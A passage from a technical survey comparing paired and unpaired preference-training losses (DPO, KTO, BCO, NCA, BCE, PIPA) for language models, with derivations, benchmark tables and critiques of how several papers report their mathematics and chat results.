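where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. The log of the left side is the BCE loss. The log of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss, and the last two terms are the excess. A low BCE loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, although nobody has to compare the two responses. The guarantee can be loose, as in outcome A, where the losses are 1.02 and 0.079.

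To tighten it, Jung and colleagues subtract a shift δ from every implicit reward:

loss for a good response = −log σ(r − δ)

loss for a bad response = −log σ(−(r − δ))

They show that the excess is smallest when δ is the average of the pair's two implicit rewards. Unpaired data has no pairs to average over, so they compute the mean implicit reward of all good responses and that of all bad ones, and set δ halfway between. In practice, δ is a running average. In their experiments on chat data, the excess was smaller with this shift than without it.

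The theoretical optimum has an odd consequence. If δ were the average within each pair, the chosen response would lie half a margin above it and the rejected response half a margin below, so the loss for the pair would be

−2 log σ(margin ÷ 2)

This depends only on the margin. Outcomes A and B would both have a loss of 0.50 and coefficients of 0.022 up and 0.022 down. BCO would then be a paired loss, and like DPO's, its value would not show whether the chosen response had become less likely. A separate baseline for each problem therefore makes the labels work as comparisons, even when the formula appears to score each response alone.

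Using a single δ for the whole dataset leaves a milder version of the problem. If every pair ended up as in outcome A, δ would drop to −1.75 and the push on the chosen responses would be 0.022, compared with 0.062 under BCE. BCO's loss doesn't change when the rewards of all responses shift by the same amount, whereas KTO's can, because KTO keeps z0 at or above zero.

In *Surgical Post-Training*, the shift mattered for the opposite reason. Implicit rewards rose during training on mathematics, so with δ at zero the coefficients for good responses shrank and learning slowed. A δ that rises with the average implicit reward keeps those coefficients larger. For a good response with an implicit reward of 2, raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the coefficient from 0.012 to 0.027. Chosen responses reached higher implicit rewards with BCO than with plain BCE, but the model also drifted further from the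 reference model.

The same paper interprets δ as a stand-in for the partition term, which is only roughly true because β log Z(x) differs between problems and δ doesn't. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) instead says BCO preserves informative gradients across samples. This fits the coefficients above, which stay large when a good response is far below the threshold.

BCO handles the algebra and geometry case by reweighting bad examples. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from a problem alone whether it comes from the good set or the bad set, then multiply the loss of each bad response by the odds that its problem belongs to the good set. The loss is multiplied by 4 for a bad response to an algebra problem with an 80 per cent chance of being in the good set, and by 0.25 for one to a geometry problem with a 20 per cent chance. This weights the bad responses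 as if they came from the same mix of problems as the good ones. The method has a drawback for reasoning data, because problems that the model never solves occur only in the bad set, so their wrong responses get very little weight.

### NCA and a target for the chosen response

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) derives an unpaired loss in another way. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the task of guessing which of two models wrote a response. The response comes from either the reference model or the best model under the usual trade-off between reward and KL divergence, each chosen with probability one half. The probability that the best model wrote it is σ(log-ratio), which is above one half exactly when the best model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.

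Chen and colleagues train the language model to make this guess, with the log-ratio multiplied by β. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

The first term makes the chosen response more likely, and the other two make both responses less likely, at half strength. For the chosen response, these opposing effects balance at an implicit reward of log 2, or 0.69. Above that level, training makes the chosen response less likely, whereas BCE and DPO have no such stopping point. With β = 0.1, the chosen response is about 1,000 times more likely at the balance point than before training.

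The best response can't have a negative implicit reward at the theoretical optimum. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the optimal model can't make every response less likely than the reference model did, and the response with the highest reward gains the most. As expected, Chen and colleagues found that on the same training pairs, the chosen responses became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO.

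NCA still needs responses grouped by problem, because the weight of the upward push on a response depends on how its reward compares with those of the other responses in the group. In a pair, this weight is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. NCA therefore belongs in the earlier table's cell for paired data with an unpaired loss.

The next table compares the losses on one pair with β = 0.1. For KTO, z0 = 0 and both weights are 1. BCO's δ is 0 at the start and −1.75 in outcome A, assuming the whole dataset moved the same way as this pair.

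| Loss | Start: chosen up | Start: rejected down | Outcome A: chosen up | Outcome A: rejected down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| BCE | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.0047 |
| KTO | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.0045 |
| BCO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| NCA | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.0024 |

### Why zero separates right from wrong

Researchers disagree about which kind of loss suits verified answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, which describes mathematics with a reliable verifier. *Surgical Post-Training* argues the reverse because a solution is either correct or incorrect, so training should raise right responses and lower wrong ones independently rather than merely rank them.

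The formula for the best model lends the second view some support. The argument here is a derivation from that formula, not a finding from either paper. Suppose a right response has a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, and the reference model solves the problem with pass rate p. Then

Z(x) = p × e^(1 ÷ β) + (1 − p)

Z(x) is an average of e^(1 ÷ β) and 1, so β log Z(x) lies between 0 and 1. The best model's implicit reward is 1 − β log Z(x) for a right response, which is never negative, and −β log Z(x) for a wrong one, which is never positive. Zero therefore separates right responses from wrong ones on every problem, and there is no need to compute Z(x). With β = 0.1, the values are as follows.

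| Pass rate of the reference model | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011 | −0.989 |
| 50% | 0.069 | −0.931 |
| 1% | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.88 | −0.12 |

The gap between right and wrong responses is always 1, but its position depends on the pass rate. Nearly the whole gap lies below zero on an easy problem, while most of it lies above zero on a very hard one. Zero is the only fixed threshold that separates right responses from wrong ones at every pass rate, because right responses approach it from above as problems get easier and wrong ones approach it from below as problems get harder.

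By this standard, BCO's δ is a compromise. If every problem had a pass rate of 50 per cent, δ for the best model would be −0.43, halfway between 0.069 and −0.931. That threshold also works for most other problems, but it fails for those with a pass rate below about 1 in 300, where even wrong responses lie above it.

The argument concerns only the sign of the implicit reward. With a threshold of zero, the best model would classify every response correctly, so BCE's labels don't conflict with the original objective. The argument doesn't show that BCE training ends at the best model. As with DPO, if the labels contain no errors, the loss can keep falling well below the values in the table.

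The argument fails for conversation, where rewards come in degrees. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to a reply with a reward of 0.6. If the reference model's other replies to that prompt have a reward of 0.2, and it writes both kinds equally often, the best implicit reward for the 0.6 reply is +0.07. If the others have a reward of 0.9, it is −0.24, and the best model would write the 0.6 reply about a tenth as often as the reference model does. An unpaired loss raises the reply's implicit reward in both cases because the label is the same, whereas a comparison with the 0.9 reply would lower it.

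A team could use the thumbs up itself as the reward, 1 or 0, and zero would then separate the classes again. But training would no longer favor the 0.9 reply.

### Where the lost probability goes

A label of "bad" doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 answers 398 in 60 per cent of cases, 408 (the correct answer) in 30 per cent and 418 in 10 per cent, and the data contain only the 418 response, labelled bad. For simplicity, treat each answer as a single token with its own adjustable score, which the model turns into a probability. A training step that lowers the score of 418 also raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities. After one step of size 1, the three probabilities are 71, 26 and 3 per cent. The correct answer has become less likely and the most common wrong answer more likely, even though the label was accurate.

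If the correct answer, 408, had started at 60 per cent and 398 at 30, the same step would have raised the probability of 408 to 71 per cent. With the original probabilities, adding a 408 response labelled good, with an equal coefficient, would have raised 408 from 30 to 56 per cent. A pair always includes such a response, but unpaired data may not.

This is the squeezing effect the previous section described for DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds, in a simplified model, that the effect is stronger when the output being pushed down is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, so the problem isn't specific to language models or to paired losses.

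The shrinking coefficients of the unpaired losses only partly limit the damage. They depend on how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, not on the probability itself. A wrong solution written by another model may already be very improbable under the trained model, but its log-ratio starts at zero, so training pushes its probability down at full strength. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes weakening this push only for rejected responses that are already extremely improbable.

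## Whether the training data need to contain pairs

If a model needs to train on both a better and a worse response to the same problem, it should learn much less when a developer removes one of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this in several experiments in their 2024 paper on KTO.

### Training on one response from each pair

The researchers started with Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already gone through SFT, and trained copies of it for one pass over the UltraFeedback chat comparisons. They trained one copy on the pairs with DPO and another with KTO on both responses from each pair, as separate good and bad examples. They trained a third copy with KTO on only the chosen or the rejected response to each prompt, so no example had a counterpart. The table shows percentage scores on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks.

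| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO on both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO on one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The first KTO run used the same pairs as DPO, so its 13.5-point lead on GSM8K comes from the loss and its settings. Removing one response from each pair lowered KTO's score by 3.5 points, leaving it 10 points ahead of DPO. This also halved the number of examples, so the missing counterparts may account for all of the drop or none of it. Even if they account for all of it, the effect is about a quarter as large as that of changing the loss.

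The experiment removes one response in each pair from the training data, but only after the two have been compared. A response in UltraFeedback is labeled "good" because it beat another response to the same prompt, so the label still reflects that comparison. A thumbs up from a user who saw only one reply does not. The result therefore suggests that the model doesn't have to be trained on both responses, but it doesn't show whether the judge has to see both.

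### Discarding most of the good examples

In a second test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B on conversational data and discarded a growing share of the good examples while keeping all the bad ones. At most, they discarded 90 per cent, which left ten bad examples for every good one and most bad examples without a counterpart. They compensated by giving each good example 13.33 times the weight of a bad one. The KTO model still outperformed a DPO model trained on all the pairs, as measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the one in the dataset.

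Discarded examples may have been useful even if a model trained without them beats DPO. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, applied a version of KTO to a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over several passes. Although they adjusted the weights to balance the two labels, removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones.

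A third test used OpenAssistant, a dataset with several independently written replies to many prompts. Keeping one reply per prompt cut the training data by 72 per cent. Mistral-7B's win rate was 60.0 per cent with DPO, 65.2 with KTO on all replies and 63.1 with KTO on one reply per prompt. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the one-reply result isn't clearly different from either of the others.

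This pattern does not depend on KTO's particular curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues also adapted PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn from a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. With this crude scoring, PPO matched DPO on all but the largest of seven models, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, though training was less stable.

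After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO across the same range of model sizes. Without SFT, it clearly beat DPO on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, but not on any of the four Pythia models. DPO without SFT also tended to produce long, rambling replies. In a separate human evaluation, people preferred the KTO model's reply to the dataset's in 72.9 per cent of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's in 62.1 per cent.

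### How reliable the GSM8K scores are

The GSM8K comparison is the closest to reasoning, but its training data was general conversation. Zephyr may have gained from KTO mostly because training brought out arithmetic skills it already had. Jindal and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, split into separate labels, and their stronger starting model improved only from 79.5 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K. They didn't run a paired loss on the same data, so the result shows only that training on individually labelled chat responses can accompany a modest gain in mathematics.

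Ethayarajh and colleagues used the default learning rate from the original DPO work for every method. That rate is usually too low for KTO, so it probably lowered KTO's results, which makes KTO's lead more convincing. But they didn't tune the rate for Zephyr, so DPO might also have done better with a different one.

All fifteen GSM8K results in the paper's main benchmark table end in .0 or .5. The full test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024), and on a set that size only about one rounded score in five should end that way. The pattern fits a subset of 200 problems, each worth half a point. The paper's appendix doesn't state the size of the test set, but the scores in its table of recommended settings fit the full set. For example, 60.20 per cent is 794 problems out of 1,319.

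If the subset had 200 problems, the 3.5-point drop from removing one response would be a difference of seven problems. That would be too small to interpret, because two models that each solve half of all such problems would differ by 5 points or more in about one comparison in three by chance alone. The 13.5-point gap between the losses would be 27 problems, which is unlikely to be chance.

### Noisy and contradictory judgements

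Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when responses are labelled separately, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For pairs, they favour DPO if the judgements contain little noise and little intransitivity, because KTO tends to ignore hard examples. Judgements are intransitive if they run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If there is enough noise or intransitivity, they favour KTO. They note that most public datasets mix the opinions of many people, which they think explains KTO's good results.

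A theorem about two responses, A and B, supports the case for KTO. Suppose a share p of judges, more than half, prefer A and the rest prefer B. With m for the margin of A over B, the average DPO loss is

−p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = p. Writing out the implicit rewards then gives the odds between the two responses under the best model:

π(A) ÷ π(B) = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β) × π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)

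If 60 per cent of judges prefer A and β is 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that starts out writing B more than 58 times as often as A will still write B more often after ideal DPO training. With a majority of 51 per cent, the factor is only about 1.5, so a much smaller initial imbalance towards B has the same result.

KTO splits the same judgements into a separate label for each response. Response A is labelled "good" in a share p of its examples and "bad" in the rest. With equal weights, these labels partly cancel, leaving an upward push on A proportional to 2p − 1 and a downward push on B in the same proportion. Each training step therefore makes A more likely relative to B, however slim the majority for A.

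This comparison is not quite fair to DPO, because the theorem compares the end point of DPO training with the direction of a KTO step. DPO also begins by making A more likely relative to B, but it stops once the margin matches the share of judges who prefer A. KTO in the theorem's setting has no stopping point, so the model could end up almost never writing B. This helps if the minority who prefer B made mistakes, but not if they have different tastes. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

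A verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response can't produce such contradictions, so the theorem is no reason to prefer KTO on verified mathematics. The verdict can still be wrong, and errors do the most damage on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the verifier accepts one in 100 wrong responses, about half of the accepted responses are wrong. Every pair needs an accepted response, so about half of the pairs train the model to prefer one wrong response over another. If each attempt is labeled separately, only about one label in 100 is wrong. This advantage of separate labels shrinks if the developer gives the rare good labels extra weight, because the false ones among them also gain weight.

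### A matched subset against the full set

In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) compared paired and unpaired data on mathematics. They used AlphaMath, a collection of right and wrong solutions to training problems from GSM8K and MATH. For the paired version, they matched each right solution with a wrong one for the same problem and discarded the surplus wrong solutions. They used the whole collection as the unpaired version.

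They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, with KTO and two losses of their own, PIPA-M and PIPA-N. All three losses are unpaired, so within each row of the table the loss stays the same and only the data changes. The scores are percentages.

| Loss and model | GSM8K, matched subset | GSM8K, full set | MATH, matched subset | MATH, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
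| KTO, DeepSeek | 76.7 | 76.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| KTO, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| PIPA-M, DeepSeek | 79.1 | 79.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| PIPA-M, Qwen | 73.8 | 74.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| PIPA-N, DeepSeek | 80.3 | 81.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| PIPA-N, Qwen | 70.9 | 74.2 | 47.3 | 52.0 |

Models trained on the full set scored an average of 1 point higher over the twelve comparisons. The whole gain comes from Qwen, whose average rose by about 2 points, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. DeepSeek-based models wrote the AlphaMath solutions, so the surplus may have contained more that was new to Qwen, but the experiment doesn't test this. Most of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

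The "unpaired" version still contains every pair in the matched subset, so the comparison measures what a team loses by discarding responses without a partner. It doesn't show how a model would do without pairs. On this evidence, the loss is between zero and a few points.

Matching also removes information about difficulty, which matters for the PIPA losses. They train a second output of the model to estimate g, the chance that a response will turn out right, given the problem and the text so far. In its simplest form, PIPA-N calculates the probability that a response is right as

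σ(log-ratio + log(g ÷ (1 − g)))

This is BCE with β = 1 and a learned threshold of log((1 − g) ÷ g) instead of zero. In a perfectly matched dataset, half of the responses to every problem are right, so g is one half before the response begins, and the threshold is zero. If the full set has four wrong solutions to a problem for each right one, g is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 1.39. The labels therefore set a separate threshold for each problem.

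Wang and colleagues found that this estimate helps. When they fixed g at one half for a DeepSeek model trained with PIPA-M, its GSM8K score fell from 78.2 to 73.5 per cent and its MATH score from 51.8 to 47.9 per cent. That run used labels on individual steps, so it doesn't directly test whole-response labels. PIPA-N's large gains on Qwen fit the idea that unmatched data gives a better estimate of difficulty, but its results on DeepSeek don't fit it.

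### What pairing costs in coverage

A team that builds pairs with a verifier can use a problem only if the model produces at least one right and one wrong response. With pass rate p and n independent samples, the chance of this is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all n responses are right and the chance that all are wrong. It gives the same result for pass rates of 5 per cent and 95 per cent.

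| Pass rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 28% |

Sampling more responses yields pairs for more problems, but it takes a great deal of computation when the pass rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a team needs 69 samples for an even chance of a pair. The dataset that Lee and colleagues used has only two to four responses per problem, so it offers few pairs for problems that DeepSeek-R1 nearly always or almost never solves.

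The filter also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of problems with pass rates of 5, 50 and 95 per cent. With eight samples per problem, the middle group makes up about 60 per cent of the problems that yield a pair, compared with a third of the whole collection.

Requiring pairs also excludes examples from chat data. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) selected 951 good and 920 bad examples for KTO. Only 614 prompts had both labels, and matching every good example with every bad one for the same prompt gave 742 pairs. These counts imply that between 515 and 643 examples, roughly three in ten, could not be paired and so could not be used for DPO. The paper trained models on the pairs with DPO and other pairwise losses, but warns that its comparison with KTO changes both the format and the amount of data.

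Problems whose responses are all right or all wrong can't form pairs. They provide plenty of unpaired labels, but each label may teach the model little. Training on eight right responses to an easy problem mostly reinforces what the model already does. If the problem is very hard and all eight responses are wrong, training lowers the probability of those responses without showing the model a right one.

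Mitra and colleagues' Orca-Math paper gives the most striking evidence on this point. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote four solutions to each of 200,000 word problems. GPT-4-Turbo had already supplied a reference solution to each, so every problem had at least one right response. But for about 80,000 problems, all four of the model's solutions were right, so they had no wrong response. For these, the researchers used wrong solutions taken from other problems. They also trained the model without those 80,000 problems, for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, where the model scored 79.9 before this round of training.

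| Loss | With borrowed wrong solutions | Without those problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.2 | 60.7 |
| KTO | 85.1 | 85.2 |

DPO lost 23.5 points and ended far below its starting level, while KTO was unaffected. The missing problems can't fully explain the drop, because KTO also trained without them. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which training makes the chosen response less likely. This is more likely when the chosen and rejected responses share more text. A failed attempt at the same problem shares more text with the correct solution than a borrowed solution does, because the borrowed one concerns different people and quantities. Without the borrowed solutions, DPO trained only on pairs of attempts at the same problem. Mitra and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Both methods also used a learning rate of 0.000001, twice the usual default for DPO, which may have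 made DPO less stable.

The borrowed examples are also pairs only in a loose sense, because the rejected response answers another question and the model can recognise it without checking any arithmetic. They were still very useful to DPO, which suggests that having a larger and more varied set of pairs mattered more than comparing right and wrong reasoning.

As a model improves, more problems have no wrong solution to pair with a correct one. In Mitra and colleagues' next round, the number of such problems rose to about 104,000. Dropping them lowered KTO's score by 1.4 points, a difference that could still be chance. *Step-KTO* (2025) reports that Pang and colleagues' paired method made less steady progress over repeated rounds of mathematics training and sometimes got worse. A shrinking supply of useful pairs may contribute to this, though the paper doesn't examine that possibility.

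Some teams use a small number of pairs to label unpaired responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) first trains a model on a few comparisons, so that it assigns higher implicit rewards to winning responses than to losing ones. The method then uses a threshold between the two groups' rewards to label a much larger set of unjudged responses as good or bad, and gradually shifts training towards them. The pairs mainly set the standard for judging. In mathematics, a verifier already provides such a standard, so the method is more useful for conversation.

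### Separating pairing from the amount of data

None of these experiments breaks up pairs while holding everything else constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed responses along with the pairing, while Wang and colleagues added unmatched responses but kept the pairs. Such side effects are hard to avoid. For example, 2,000 responses cover 1,000 problems when paired but 2,000 when each problem has only one response, so a team that keeps the number of responses constant changes the number of problems.

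A developer could isolate the effect of pairing by starting with 1,000 problems that each have at least two right and two wrong responses. One model would train on a right and a wrong response to every problem. The other would train on two right responses to a random half of the problems and two wrong responses to the rest. Both would train on the same problems, with the same number of responses and overall balance of labels. If both used an unpaired loss, any difference in accuracy beyond chance would come from having right and wrong responses to the same problem.

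*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) ran a related comparison at set data sizes of 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. It used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to answer either with or without written reasoning. In one condition, each question had both kinds of answer, and in the other, each question had only one kind. Models trained with one kind of answer per question were better at leaving out the reasoning when told to. But neither kind of answer was marked as better, so the result doesn't settle whether preference data need to contain pairs.

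## Which kind of loss does better when pairs are available

KTO beat DPO by a large margin on GSM8K when both were trained on the same pairs of chat replies. Several teams have also compared paired and unpaired losses on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and their results conflict.

### Three losses on the UltraInteract pairs

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, KTO and NCA while building a family of open models called Eurus. Their dataset, UltraInteract, contains 220,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect attempt at a mathematics, coding or logic problem. They judged attempts against reference solutions, so they didn't need people or models to state preferences.

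The team first trained the 7-billion-parameter Eurus model with SFT on correct attempts and chat data. They then trained one copy with each of the three losses, for one pass over the UltraInteract pairs and 340,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback. All three runs used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
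| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| GSM-Plus (variations on GSM8K) | 52.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| TheoremQA (university level) | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| ASDiv (short word problems) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 55.5 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 59.1 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| LeetCode (contest programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
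| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Coding over several turns | 15.4 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

DPO made the model worse on eight of the twelve tests. The LeetCode scores fit a set of 180 problems, which would mean that the model went from solving 36 to solving 15, a drop too large to attribute to chance. KTO and NCA raised all five single-turn mathematics scores, but neither improved the LeetCode score.

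The results at 70 billion parameters were similar. The DPO run failed altogether because the implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity. KTO raised the average from 57.1 to 58.4 and NCA raised it to 59.0, again with gains on all five mathematics tests. But KTO also cut the LeetCode score from 33.3 to 26.1 and the MBPP score from 74.2 to 68.2. These experiments therefore support unpaired losses much more strongly for mathematics than for programming.

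Chen and colleagues used the same pairs and settings in the NCA paper, and two of them were also on the Eurus team. Their results extend the comparison to two more models, but so much overlap means they don't independently confirm it. The table shows the average score across eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
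| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA leads by a wide margin in both rows, but for different reasons. Mixtral had already gone through SFT on UltraInteract's chosen responses. NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points, and most of the gap comes from DPO lowering it by 6.2. Mistral-7B had not had this SFT, and NCA raised its SVAMP score from 26.9 to 65.3, while DPO raised it to 34.1. NCA makes the chosen responses more likely, so plain imitation of them may have achieved much of the same gain. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for SFT alone on these pairs for Mistral-7B, so it is unknown how much.

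The gap also seems to depend on the task. On UltraFeedback, with two responses per prompt, Chen and colleagues compared NCA with a loss that practically reduces to DPO in this case. The DPO-like loss scored higher on two chat tests, with 73.8 against 73.2 on MT-Bench and 90.7 against 89.9 on AlpacaEval. The DPO, KTO and NCA versions of the 7-billion-parameter Eurus model all scored 7.38 out of 10 on MT-Bench. DPO had damaged the model's mathematics and coding without making it worse at conversation.

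### The explanation from rewards

Yuan and colleagues examined the implicit rewards during training to find the cause. Under DPO, the reward of the chosen responses fell below zero, which is likelihood displacement. Under KTO and NCA, it rose and stayed positive. At the end of training, the reward of the chosen responses was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO, and the models' average scores followed the same order. They concluded that raising the reward of chosen responses is especially useful in reasoning. They argue that a chat prompt has many good replies, so a model can lose some of them without much harm, whereas a mathematics problem has far fewer correct responses than incorrect ones.

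The argument is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for a correlation. Three scores would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. At 70 billion parameters, NCA had a higher average than KTO, and the published reward curves cover only the smaller model. A falling reward could also result from a training run that went too far, in which case a gentler DPO run might have avoided both the fall and the damage.

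The team acted on its explanation when it trained a separate reward model, which scores responses but does not write them. For the reasoning pairs, it added the two BCE terms to the usual paired loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) − log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the combined loss reached 87.0 per cent. It reached 77.5 without the unpaired BCE terms and 84.2 without the paired term, so the unpaired terms contributed more, but the paired term still helped. The differences nearly vanished when the reward model was used to pick the best of sixteen solutions to each MATH problem. Accuracy was then 17.3 per cent with the combined loss, 16.9 without the BCE terms and 17.1 without the paired term.

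### DPO ahead on corrupted digits

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, reached the opposite result with Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model. They split the reference solutions to GSM8K's training problems into steps and left out steps without digits. They paired each correct step with a copy in which they had replaced the digits at random, so that "340 + 68 = 408" might become "915 + 20 = 736". The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

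| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7 |
| SFT | 55.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 |
| IPO | 56.4 |
| ORPO | 55.4 |
| KTO | 54.6 |

IPO is a paired loss that aims for a fixed margin, and ORPO combines imitation with a comparison. DPO beat KTO by 4.3 points, or 57 problems, a gap that would rarely arise by chance on a test of this size. Its lead of 33 problems over IPO could more easily have arisen by chance. Lahlou and colleagues say they tuned each method extensively and separately, and that an earlier benchmark study also found DPO ahead of its variants.

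DPO's success here is surprising because near-copies should be the kind of pair most likely to cause displacement. However, each response was a single step, unlike the longer solutions in other experiments. A random digit is also a crude mistake, so a model can easily tell the two steps apart.

In the same experiments, changing the source of the rejected steps while keeping the loss the same moved the score by up to 7.9 points, whereas changing the loss moved it by at most 4.3. DPO reached 56.1 per cent when the rejected steps came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, and 53.7 when they came from Gemma-2B, which is smaller still. With three rejected steps for every correct one, the scores ranged from 51.4 for Gemma-2B to 59.3 for corrupted digits.

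### Surgical Post-Training and corrected mistakes

The fullest recent comparison favours the unpaired losses again. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025 that had already learned to reason and follow instructions. The researchers built their pairs in three steps:

1. They had Qwen3-8B attempt competition-style problems and kept the attempts that reached a wrong final answer.
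2. They gave each attempt to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told it to replace only the faulty reasoning and keep the original style.
3. They dropped corrections that still had a wrong final answer or that departed too far from the original.

The correction is the chosen response and the original attempt the rejected one. In the running example, Gemini would change 58 to 68 and 398 to 408 and leave everything else alone. To measure how far a correction departs from the original, the researchers used

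change ratio = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the corrected response)

The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The filter kept pairs with a ratio of up to 0.6, so at least 40 per cent of a correction had to come from the original. That limit is loose for edits described as "surgical", though many corrections changed less than it allowed.

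About 4,000 pairs remained. The researchers trained a copy of the model with each loss for two passes over them, with β set to 0.1. The first column of scores in the table averages six mathematics tests: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. The second column, calculated from the published scores, averages only the three largest: MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three largest | Connect Four | IFEval |
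|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 57.7 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 53.7 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on Qwen's own correct solutions | 47.3 | 59.1 | 3.1 | 81.5 |
| SFT on the corrections | 50.5 | 60.6 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| BCE on the corrections only | 45.3 | 58.1 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 59.2 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 61.0 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

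On the six-test average, DPO gained 0.1 points, BCE 4.7 and BCO 5.3. The paper cites this as evidence that unpaired losses suit verified answers better.

Much of this gap comes from the small tests. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each counts as much towards the average as MATH-500. On AIME 2024, BCE beat DPO by 11.3 points. The paper describes sixteen attempts per AIME problem, but a score such as 22.0 is impossible over 480 answers. All the AIME scores in the comparison of losses fit five attempts per problem, or 150 answers. If there were five attempts, BCE got 50 answers right on AIME 2024 and DPO got 33, on the same 30 problems.

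On the three largest tests, DPO improved the model by 1.5 points, BCE by 3.4 and BCO by 4.2. Both unpaired losses still beat DPO, but BCE's lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.8. The difference between BCE and BCO is even smaller. BCO did better on Olympiad and AMC, but BCE did better on AIME 2024 and, the paper found, preserved general abilities slightly better.

The published margins of error aren't enough to tell which kind of loss does better. They account for repeated sampling from one trained model but not for repeated training, which can also change the result.

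### How much the corrections achieve without a comparison

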